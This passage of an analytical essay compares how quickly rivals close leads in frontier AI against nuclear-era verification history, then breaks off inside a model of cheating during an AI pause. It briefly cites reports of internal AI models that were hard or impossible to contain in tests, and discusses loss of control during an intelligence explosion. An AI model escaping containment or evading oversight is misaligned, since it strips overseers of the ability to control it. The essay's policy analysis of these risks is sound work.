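In November the government turned to the followers' supply of computing power. Chinese developers could not import advanced Nvidia chips, but they had been renting them in data centres abroad. The licence rule of 19 November covers this practice, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

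The sources behind the Reuters report on Moonshot expected that losing this capacity altogether would at least double the time between its major releases. That alone would lengthen its average lag, because

average lag = lag on release + half the time between releases

If Moonshot is three months behind on the day of each release, its lag averages six months when it releases a model every six months and nine months when it releases one a year. Less computing power would probably make each new model weaker too, which would lengthen the lag further. But the sources were describing a complete loss of access, and the rule allows the government to grant licences. The rule is also too recent for its effect to be visible in any model.

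The rule could delay GLM-5.3's successor by tightening chip controls, but it could do little about GLM-5.3 and other models that are already public. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on another effect of catch-up, the spread of Chinese models within the American economy. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies that use them. The models are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs called their use a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive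 infrastructure, and to support American open models as replacements.

These measures would make the United States less dependent on its followers but would not slow them down. They also would not affect hackers, who can download a model without a federal contract. But the report shows that a slightly weaker model can win users from a better one, so a lead in ability does not guarantee a lead in deployment.

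### A temporary lead

Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor was short. By mid-July, at most 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 76.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's best model. Chinese developers took about four months to produce an open model with the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview, and by October they had not clearly matched its reliability. Restricting access to Mythos Preview did not prevent these advances. It may have slowed them, but nobody knows how soon K3 or GLM-5.3 would have improved if their developers could have queried Mythos Preview in April.

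This lead was temporary but had practical value. Nothing suggests that it was growing beyond the followers' reach, and GLM-5.3 is good evidence that one developer's breakthrough in a dangerous skill can spread within months, even when its maker guards the model. But Anthropic had announced its success, as OpenAI had with o1, so this is weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its success secret.

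Anthropic also used its head start to repair software flaws. A government with the same model could instead have kept the flaws secret and used them to plant hidden access in a rival's networks. Some of that access might have survived after the rival had an equally good model, in which case a short lead would have had lasting effects. How much damage such a campaign could do to a well-defended military is unknown, because the simulated network that the best models took over had nobody defending it.

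## Leads inside laboratories: unreleased models and automated research

Every follower described so far knew which capabilities it was trying to match. OpenAI published o1's scores and sold access to its answers. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but announced what the model could do. A government that broke an agreement by training a model in secret would neither announce the model's capabilities nor sell access to it, so its rivals cannot assume they would catch up as fast as DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI.

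| Leader's model | Announcement | Access to its answers | Published test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Before full release | Anyone who paid | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | On completion of testing | Selected organisations | Yes |
| Models behind the 2026 cryptography findings | Findings only, some time later | None | None |
| A covert training run | None | None | None |

### Why a secret lead could last longer

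Researchers can measure the lag between two models only if they can test both. If a laboratory had built a model two years ahead of its rivals and kept it secret, Epoch AI's index would not reflect it. The estimates of four to nine months therefore cover only the leads that laboratories have chosen to reveal.

The followers in those estimates were also working at full speed. DeepSeek released V3 just three months after OpenAI announced o1, so it must have been well advanced already. Under an agreement that limits training, the states that complied would have stopped or shrunk their largest runs, and they would have no reason to resume until they suspected cheating. Unless they made the same discovery by chance,

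duration of a secret lead = time to notice + time to restart + time to catch up

Suppose a rival takes ten months to notice a covert run, three to assemble chips and staff, and six to match the result. The lead then lasts 19 months, even though the matching itself is as quick as it has been for publicly released models. Six months may be optimistic, because the rival would have none of the model's answers to distil and no scores showing which approach had worked.

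Secrecy also handicaps the leader. It cannot earn money for more chips by selling the model, learn from customers or recruit openly, and it can use only the chips it can hide. It also starts from the same published research as everyone else. These handicaps make a secret lead harder to gain, but they do little to help rivals close an existing one.

### Stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI

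*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that many employees no longer thought the stronger models could be released safely. The companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones at all.

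Mills's sources gave no scores or dates, so nobody can convert "far more powerful" into a lead in months. People who want a company to slow down also have a reason to stress how strong its models are. But in at least one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

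If the leaders did stop releasing their best models, followers could draw level with the public frontier while falling further behind the real one.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, charted several unnamed Anthropic models beside the public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unnamed models shared dates with public models and differed from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's trend of 29 points a year. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the small difference is little evidence about models that Anthropic has not released in any form. METR also had permission to share very little of the data.

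Companies have a commercial reason to disclose so little. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hesitated to publish internal measurements because doing so "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

### Two laboratories find weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had told the US government, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

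This is some evidence that secret breakthroughs do not stay unique for long, because two laboratories made the same kind of discovery without either publishing anything for the other to copy. But both are American companies at the frontier with enormous computing power, so it is much weaker evidence that a follower with a tenth as much could do the same. Without the dates, nobody outside the laboratories can tell whether one was a week or several months ahead of the other.

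Outsiders learned of the findings only because the companies and the government chose to disclose them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week. On Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency cited private disclosures from AI companies and called for organizations to immediately speed up the replacement of older encryption. Even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was until Saturday's joint statement, which concerned different weaknesses from those in Monday's announcement.

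A government that made such a discovery could keep it secret and try to read its rivals' messages. The rivals could end this by changing their encryption, but the government would still have the messages it had already read. Changing encryption is also slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what the weaknesses are, expect to finish changing the encryption on their own systems in the first half of 2027. By going public, they gave other organisations a reason to start, but they also told every other laboratory that there was something to find, much as OpenAI had done with o1.

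### How a lead could grow when AI does AI research

A laboratory can use its best model to write code, run experiments and help design the next model, so the laboratory with the best model should do research fastest. This acceleration widens the gap in ability between the leader's models and a follower's, but it does not by itself lengthen the lead in months. If each laboratory's speed depends only on how good its own models are, a follower six months behind will reach each stage of the leader's progress six months later and speed up there as the leader did.

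Suppose that automated research makes progress ten times faster, and that the follower automates its research six months after the leader does. Before either automates, the leader is ahead by six months of ordinary progress. In the six months when only the leader has automated research, it makes five years of ordinary progress. The follower is still six months behind, but the leader's advantage is now about a quarter of the 20-year gap in equipment that Aschenbrenner cites from the Gulf War.

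The lag itself lengthens if the follower gains less from automation than the leader did at the same stage. The most likely reason is a shortage of chips. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can use more of the best AI systems for their own research than competitors can, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. In April 2026 its analyst thought these gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet "game-changing".

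How long the acceleration continues depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose the first step of progress takes six months, each step doubles the speed of research, and each needs 1.5 times as much work as the last. The second step then takes 4.5 months and the third 3.4, and on paper any number of steps would fit into two years. If each step instead needs three times as much work as the last, the steps take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, so progress slows even though AI keeps making the researchers more productive.

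### Whether this has begun

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind its measures of researchers' activity, because research has many other bottlenecks.

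Its November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that in October agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

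A generous calculation puts a limit on what this could do for the pace of research. Suppose that all of OpenAI's research consisted of such tasks and that agents finished their share instantly. People would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go

1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.9 times as fast

The same calculation gives 1.3 for March. The true figures are probably lower, since researchers choose which tasks to hand over, have to check the results and still wait for experiments to run. Such a speed-up would matter commercially, but it is far below the tenfold one that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine.

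Giving researchers this much AI help is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the roughly $350,000 a year that Epoch AI estimates a junior research scientist there earns. A follower short of chips could not easily give its staff as much help.

The most striking sign of acceleration comes from OpenAI's record of "pretraining loss", also called log-perplexity. This measures how badly a model predicts text before it goes through later stages such as reinforcement learning:

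loss = average of −log p(the token that actually came next)

Cotra and Denain analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall that would take more than five years at the old rate would take nine months at the new one.

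Automated research is one possible cause, but gw (2026) proposes a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. That would produce a steep fall for a while, then a return to roughly the old rate.

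Broader measures of ability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggestion in December that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so a model that predicts text much better may not solve problems much better. METR had also found in November that public models' research abilities were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

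Earlier accelerations also give reason for caution. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models had a speedup of about the same size, but not until late 2025. Both jumps may therefore have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic took up later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, these were one-off gains, and Anthropic made them about a year after OpenAI.

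Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of how much AI is speeding up its AI development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good results to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its top executives, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Something may have changed in those weeks, but the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests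 on measurements.

On this evidence, AI is already making AI researchers more productive. It is much less clear that this has made any laboratory's lead grow.

### A simulation of a compounding lead

Sytsma simulated a leading bloc and a following bloc over years rather than months, using 4,000 combinations of assumptions. A lead counted as a decisive economic advantage if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Between 40% and 60% of runs met this standard, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how capital adjusted.

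The leader could get there in three ways:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.
- **Development flywheel:** widespread use produces data that improve the models, which leads to more use.
- **Hardware moat:** income from AI buys more chips, which bring better models and more income.

Self-reinforcing progress at the frontier played a part in 96% of the runs that met the test. In 82 runs the leader succeeded through accumulation alone, nearly always through the hardware moat. The flywheel was almost never enough on its own. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years for an intelligence explosion, though some took only three, and about 14.5 years for accumulation. Starting from equal incomes, reaching a hundredfold gap in ten years requires the ratio of the two incomes to grow by 58% a year.

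The 40% to 60% is a share of the assumptions Sytsma tried, not the probability of such an outcome, and it would change if the ranges did. Sytsma also warns that the model tracks income, not military power, and leaves out alliances and third countries.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once it could see the income gap, and found that weak measures taken early worked better than strong ones taken late. One response was to slow the leader's research and restrict its ability to scale up. Even when the follower waited until the gap was fivefold, this prevented a decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12% of those driven by an intelligence explosion.

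These results apply only partly to a hidden project. The flywheel depends on users and the hardware moat depends on income, and a hidden project would have little of either. An intelligence explosion is the only pathway that could operate in secret, and a late response failed most often on that pathway. A hidden project also would not produce an income gap to alert the follower. But the leader in the simulation has a whole economy behind it, so the simulation is no evidence that a small hidden laboratory could do the same.

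### How rivals could close a secret lead

Theft could undo much of the advantage of secrecy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally placed at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take more than a few months. A thief that copied the weights of an automated researcher could also speed up its own research, provided it had enough chips to run many copies. However, the thief would first have to know that the model existed, and a secret government project might guard its model better than a company does.

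Staff also take knowledge with them when they leave. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Confidentiality agreements do not stop departing staff from using general know-how. Epoch AI responds that people move in both directions, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. A government could also restrict the movement of people who worked on a covert project. If AI did most of the research, fewer people would know how it worked.

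Knowledge of algorithms has become more valuable. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than outsiders usually assumed. Followers benefit because algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, but leaders can also hide them more easily.

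Abiri argues more generally that AI leads erode too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. Abiri attributes this to cheaper computing, open publication, leaks and staff changing jobs. These figures cover only public models, so they don't rule out a larger lead in secret ones. A secret project could still lose its lead through leaks and staff departures, but not through open publication.

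Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead could become large enough to be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of levels. AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a large gap is hard to build if extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, because advancing the frontier then takes more resources than catching up with it. They concede that AI might improve algorithms fast enough to offset this.

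They also argue that rivals might sabotage or attack a leading project, though this would work against a covert project only if rivals could find it. Finally, an intelligence explosion raises the risk that nobody stays in control of the AI, and a state cannot use an advantage it does not control. Mills's sources lend this some support, since they describe internal models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Loss of control would hardly help a rival, however, because it would face the same uncontrolled AI.

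Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of these arguments conclusive. In an illustrative game, they lower the estimated value to a state of racing alone only modestly, from 4 to 3, which is also the value of mutual restraint. Their case against racing therefore depends more on its dangers than on a belief that leads are bound to fade.

### Signs that a lead is compounding

The clearest sign that a leader was pulling away would be a lag that grew from one milestone to the next, measured between the dates each laboratory first had the ability. For example, followers might need six months to match one advance, nine for the next and fourteen for the one after. A constant lag with faster progress would be a weaker sign, because the follower would fall further behind in ability but still reach each milestone after the same delay. Release dates are not enough to distinguish these cases if laboratories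 hold back their best models for varying periods.

Another test is whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling steeply. If gw is right about the backlog, the fall should level off once OpenAI has used up the delayed research and spare compute. If automated research is the cause, the fall should continue through several more models and be steepest at the laboratories that can run the most AI researchers. Kaplan has published Anthropic's curve, so outsiders can begin to compare two leading companies. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, though, so they would also need to compare finished models.

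Improvement on research tasks would be most informative where agents are now weakest. Raising agents' 79% success rate at checking training runs would save little time if people still had to write most of the difficult code. A large rise in their 25% success rate at writing that code, together with more progress from the same number of staff and chips, would be better evidence that AI had removed a bottleneck.

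Sytsma's slower pathways would show up in the leader's share of AI income and chips. If that share kept rising even as followers matched its models, the leader could be building a lasting advantage that benchmarks would not show. A rival government could track these shares through company accounts and satellite images of data centres. It would have to rely on the leader's openness or on spies for the internal dates, loss curves and success rates.

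## The American nuclear monopoly and the 1963 test-ban inspections

The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, much sooner than the Americans expected. If rivals can soon close any lead, that experience should have made the United States worry less about secret programmes. Yet in 1963 it was still arguing with the Soviet Union about how many times a year inspectors could look for hidden nuclear tests.

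### The Soviet test of August 1949

The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own in secret on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, writes that Soviet leaders wanted secrecy to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their weapons work. The Soviet leaders did not know that the United States could detect a test from outside Soviet territory.

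A nuclear explosion in the open air throws up radioactive debris, which the wind carries for thousands of miles. According to Physics Today (1996), the US Air Force had fitted three squadrons of weather planes with filter-paper scoops and flew them on routes including Japan, Alaska and the North Pole. On 3 September a plane flying from Japan to Alaska came back with radioactive filters. All 111 earlier alarms had natural causes, but this time further flights collected more debris, the Navy found some in rainwater, and British planes picked up traces north of Scotland. Chemical analysis showed that the bomb contained plutonium and had exploded in the last days of August. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

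American forecasts had been much worse than American detection. In 1948 and 1949, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, and possibly by mid-1950. CIA analysts who were not up to date on the detection work repeated the 1953 estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test. They had also overlooked evidence from the agency's own spies that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making purified calcium, which was used to produce uranium metal.

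Soviet spies had been more successful. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, writes that intelligence on the American programme saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Lobner writes in *CIA's 1950 Nuclear Security Assessments After the Soviet's First Nuclear Test* that the first Soviet bomb may have been very similar to the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Espionage explains only part of the surprise, however. Holloway estimates that without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951, still about two years or more before the forecast date. The Americans had also underestimated Soviet science and industry. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract the plutonium itself. DeepSeek likewise needed its own strong base model to make use of OpenAI's example.

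### Why the monopoly was not decisive

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, but the United States had few ways to use it. The country had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948, and a large crew needed about two days to assemble each of the early ones. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or keep the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe. There was also little public support for attacking a country that had been an ally until 1945.

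The American government tried to use its nuclear lead to secure an agreement. SIPRI's *Verification* describes the plan that Bernard Baruch presented on 14 June 1946, under which an international authority would take charge of all development and use of atomic energy. The controls would come into effect in stages. Even as the only nuclear power, the United States was unwilling to rely on promises, and it would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and rejected the plan.

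The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a lead of several years is not always decisive, but the reasons are particular to the bomb. Each weapon took scarce material and a lot of work. By the time the American stockpile passed a thousand, in 1953, the Soviet Union could strike back.

### The hydrogen bomb

The American government did not conclude from the loss of its monopoly that nuclear leads were too brief to matter. In October 1949, Air Force intelligence reported that Soviet bombers could already reach the north-western United States with atomic weapons. But Burr writes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953.

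On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. The weapon gets much of its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme, but supporters feared that the Soviet Union would build the bomb first. Paul Nitze, then a State Department official, took part in the decision, according to Pomper's *In Memoriam*. He also led the drafting of NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a huge increase in military spending, partly in response to the Soviet atomic bomb.

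The American lead in hydrogen weapons was also short. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, but it was the size of a small building and no bomber could carry it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a much less powerful bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. It tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the American test. The lag was nine months or three years depending on which Soviet test counts as a match, and the lag between AI models depends on a similar choice.

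On both occasions the follower caught up within about four years, and the leader reacted by trying to get ahead again. The Soviet Union also changed its behaviour long before its arsenal equalled the American one. According to Burr, having the bomb made Stalin more willing to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950.

### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. By early 1963 they could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but underground tests were harder to detect because the ground can trap the debris, leaving only a tremor that may look like an earthquake. Someone would have to visit the site to be sure that the tremor came from a nuclear test.

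The proposed number of inspections changed considerably during the talks. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviet Union proposed three inspections and the United States 20. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three because of a misunderstanding. He believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested two to four in private conversations held without an interpreter. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In February 1963 the United States lowered its proposal to seven.

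In March 1963, Adrian Fisher, deputy head of the American disarmament agency, told senators what the inspectors would be looking for. His staff had reviewed the roughly 170 suspicious tremors that occurred in and around the Soviet Union in a typical year. They excluded those under the sea, those deeper than anyone could dig, and those in which the ground first moved inward, since an explosion pushes it outward. That left 30 to 40 they could not easily explain.

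Suppose that 35 such events remain, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test when they visit one. If the 35 include a single secret test, seven inspections have a 7 in 35 chance of finding it. If they include five tests, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(30, 7) ÷ C(35, 7) ≈ 70%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k events from n. The two governments' offers compare as follows:

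| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single test | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 38% |
| 7 | 20% | 70% |

Real inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious events, and worse if they searched the wrong place. But no calculation of this kind can show that seven is enough and three is too few. A government that greatly feared being caught might not risk a 38% chance of it, while one that expected to talk its way out might accept a 70% chance. How much uncertainty to accept was a political judgement, as Daley also concludes.

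American officials had a technical reason for demanding fewer inspections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said at the same hearing (printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963) that scientists had cut their estimate of the number of Soviet earthquakes by more than half. Fewer earthquakes meant fewer false alarms to check. The lower estimate explains why the demand fell, but not why it had started at 20 inspections or why it should stop at seven.

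American officials with access to the same evidence also disagreed with one another. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963) records a meeting with President Kennedy the day before, which Nitze attended. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara counted about 60 suspicious events a year, well above Fisher's figure, and thought that six, or eight to ten, inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test. The argument for the American position was that a single secret test would teach the Soviet Union little, while a series would be too likely to be detected. CIA director John McCone disagreed because he thought careful planners could conduct a useful series undetected by spreading it over several sites.

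The Soviet Union also had little to gain from inspections. Rusk pointed out that it could learn a great deal about the United States from American newspapers and ordinary spying. The Americans had no comparable way to learn about the sparsely populated Soviet interior. To the Soviets, each inspection looked like a concession in return for nothing, and Khrushchev regarded more than three as equivalent to espionage.

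Rusk thought the dispute over the number of inspections had become a distraction. He said a hundred inspections would give no assurance if the rules about who went, where they could search and how they chose the site were bad, and the Soviet negotiators would not discuss those rules. So it is far from certain that compromising on five inspections would have produced a treaty.

In July Khrushchev refused all inspections. The three governments settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal. The United States had been unwilling to accept a ban that a few secret underground explosions might evade. The treaty it signed provided for no inspections and let the Soviet Union openly carry out any number of underground tests.

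### The case for tolerating some doubt

Rusk argued that fast catch-up was a reason to accept imperfect inspections. He doubted that either side could make a major military gain through more testing without the other making a similar or offsetting one. In his words, "nature does not yield up its secrets with political favoritism". If a secret test taught Soviet scientists something, American scientists would probably learn it before long.

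He also told the senators that no system could be foolproof, so any tests that escaped detection had to be too limited to alter the military balance substantially. The United States would stay ready to resume testing if the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty. He could accept some undetected cheating because the American arsenal was already large and varied and the laboratories would be able to respond. The ability to catch up would have been much less reassuring if one successful series of tests could have disarmed the United States.

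### Nitze's standard

Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the best-known statement of this reasoning in 1988, while the Senate was considering the INF Treaty. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes Nitze's definition of effective verification, which required the United States to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Verification can therefore be effective even if it never detects small violations, as long as inspectors find large ones early enough for a response.

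Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reports that Nitze told senators no system could guarantee that the Soviet Union had not hidden some missiles. Nitze argued that hiding a significant force would be costly and risky, and that the missiles would become less reliable without test flights. Senator Jesse Helms answered that, by one American intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union might have 300 more such missiles than the 650 it had declared.

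The idea was older than Nitze's wording. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), an Ohio State University paper on an earlier treaty, distinguished between protecting the country and detecting "every nuance" of Soviet behaviour. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it met much the same test as Nitze's. Reagan's officials thought this standard too lax, because a government that cheated in small ways without consequences could still gain politically. They asked for "effective" verification, which would catch some of those violations too, though the Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitoring should reveal patterns of marginal violations.

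The INF Treaty soon showed the difference between meeting Nitze's standard and detecting every violation. In 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the Soviet Union was supposed to have eliminated by the previous November. The United States learned only then that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 SS-23s to three of its allies. Inspectors had missed all of them. Yet by May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty, about 25 times as many. The monitoring probably met Nitze's standard despite the missed missiles, since 72 missiles in the hands of collapsing allies did little to threaten the United States.

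### How far the comparison holds for AI

The Soviet Union could not test a bomb in the air without spreading debris across the Pacific, and seismometers in other countries detected even underground tests. An AI developer, however, can train and test a model inside one building, and satellite images can reveal the building but not what its chips are doing.

Nuclear cheating also took longer to yield an advantage. According to the Mershon Center paper, a major weapon took ten years or more to go from research to deployment, and a cheat would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. If American intelligence had only an even chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be about 6% (0.5^4). A trained AI model, by contrast, needs no production line, because its owner can run as many copies as it has chips for. Unlike a hidden missile, the model also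 does not become unreliable in storage.

AI developers can also catch up in ways that the Soviet Union could not. They can distill a leading model through a paid service, which has no nuclear equivalent. Stealing a model's weights yields the finished product, whereas Soviet engineers with stolen drawings of the American bomb still had to make plutonium. Both differences suggest that catching up with a commercial AI model should take less than the four years the Soviet Union needed.

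The most important difference may be what each side stood to lose. By 1963 each could do terrible damage to the other, and a few secret tests would not have changed that. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on accepting this mutual vulnerability, and he doubts that an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly would offer the same basis for restraint. A state that fell behind in AI would still have some protection from its nuclear weapons. But if the leader's AI could find the lagging state's submarines, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, that state could not count on those weapons, and a single hidden training run might be a militarily significant violation.

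## A model of secret cheating during an AI pause

Nitze's standard for arms control requires inspectors to find a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how early inspectors would have to find a violation of an agreement to pause AI development. He combines a formula for how fast a follower catches up with a game-theoretic model of when governments would cheat. His example is Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China.

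### Plan A

Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They jointly supervise AI development until AI matches top human experts in 2035, then pause it until 2040 while researchers work on making AI safe. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen says the plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

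The plan assumes that neither government trusts the other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says they would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. The planners expect to find at least 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, though *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about how such projects would develop.

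Developers would also have to publish their research as they did it, so that rivals could spot a violation in a declared data centre almost immediately. If the agreement collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada, so that neither country would have to bomb the other's home territory. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, discusses these arrangements in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance.

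### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In Gan's model a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which here means copying what the leader has discovered. The simplest version needs four symbols:

- **G** is the gap in capability between leader and follower, and G₀ is its size when the leader halts.
- **a** is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research.
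- **δ** is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by copying.
- **T\*** is the number of months it needs to catch up after the leader halts.

The follower's progress each month is a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

where t is the number of months since the halt. The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero, which happens when e^(δt) = 1 + δG₀/a. Let u stand for δG₀/a, the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. Then

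T\* = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

This is longer than the follower's original lag. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was covering a + δG₀ each month, so its lag was L = G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

T\* ÷ L = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

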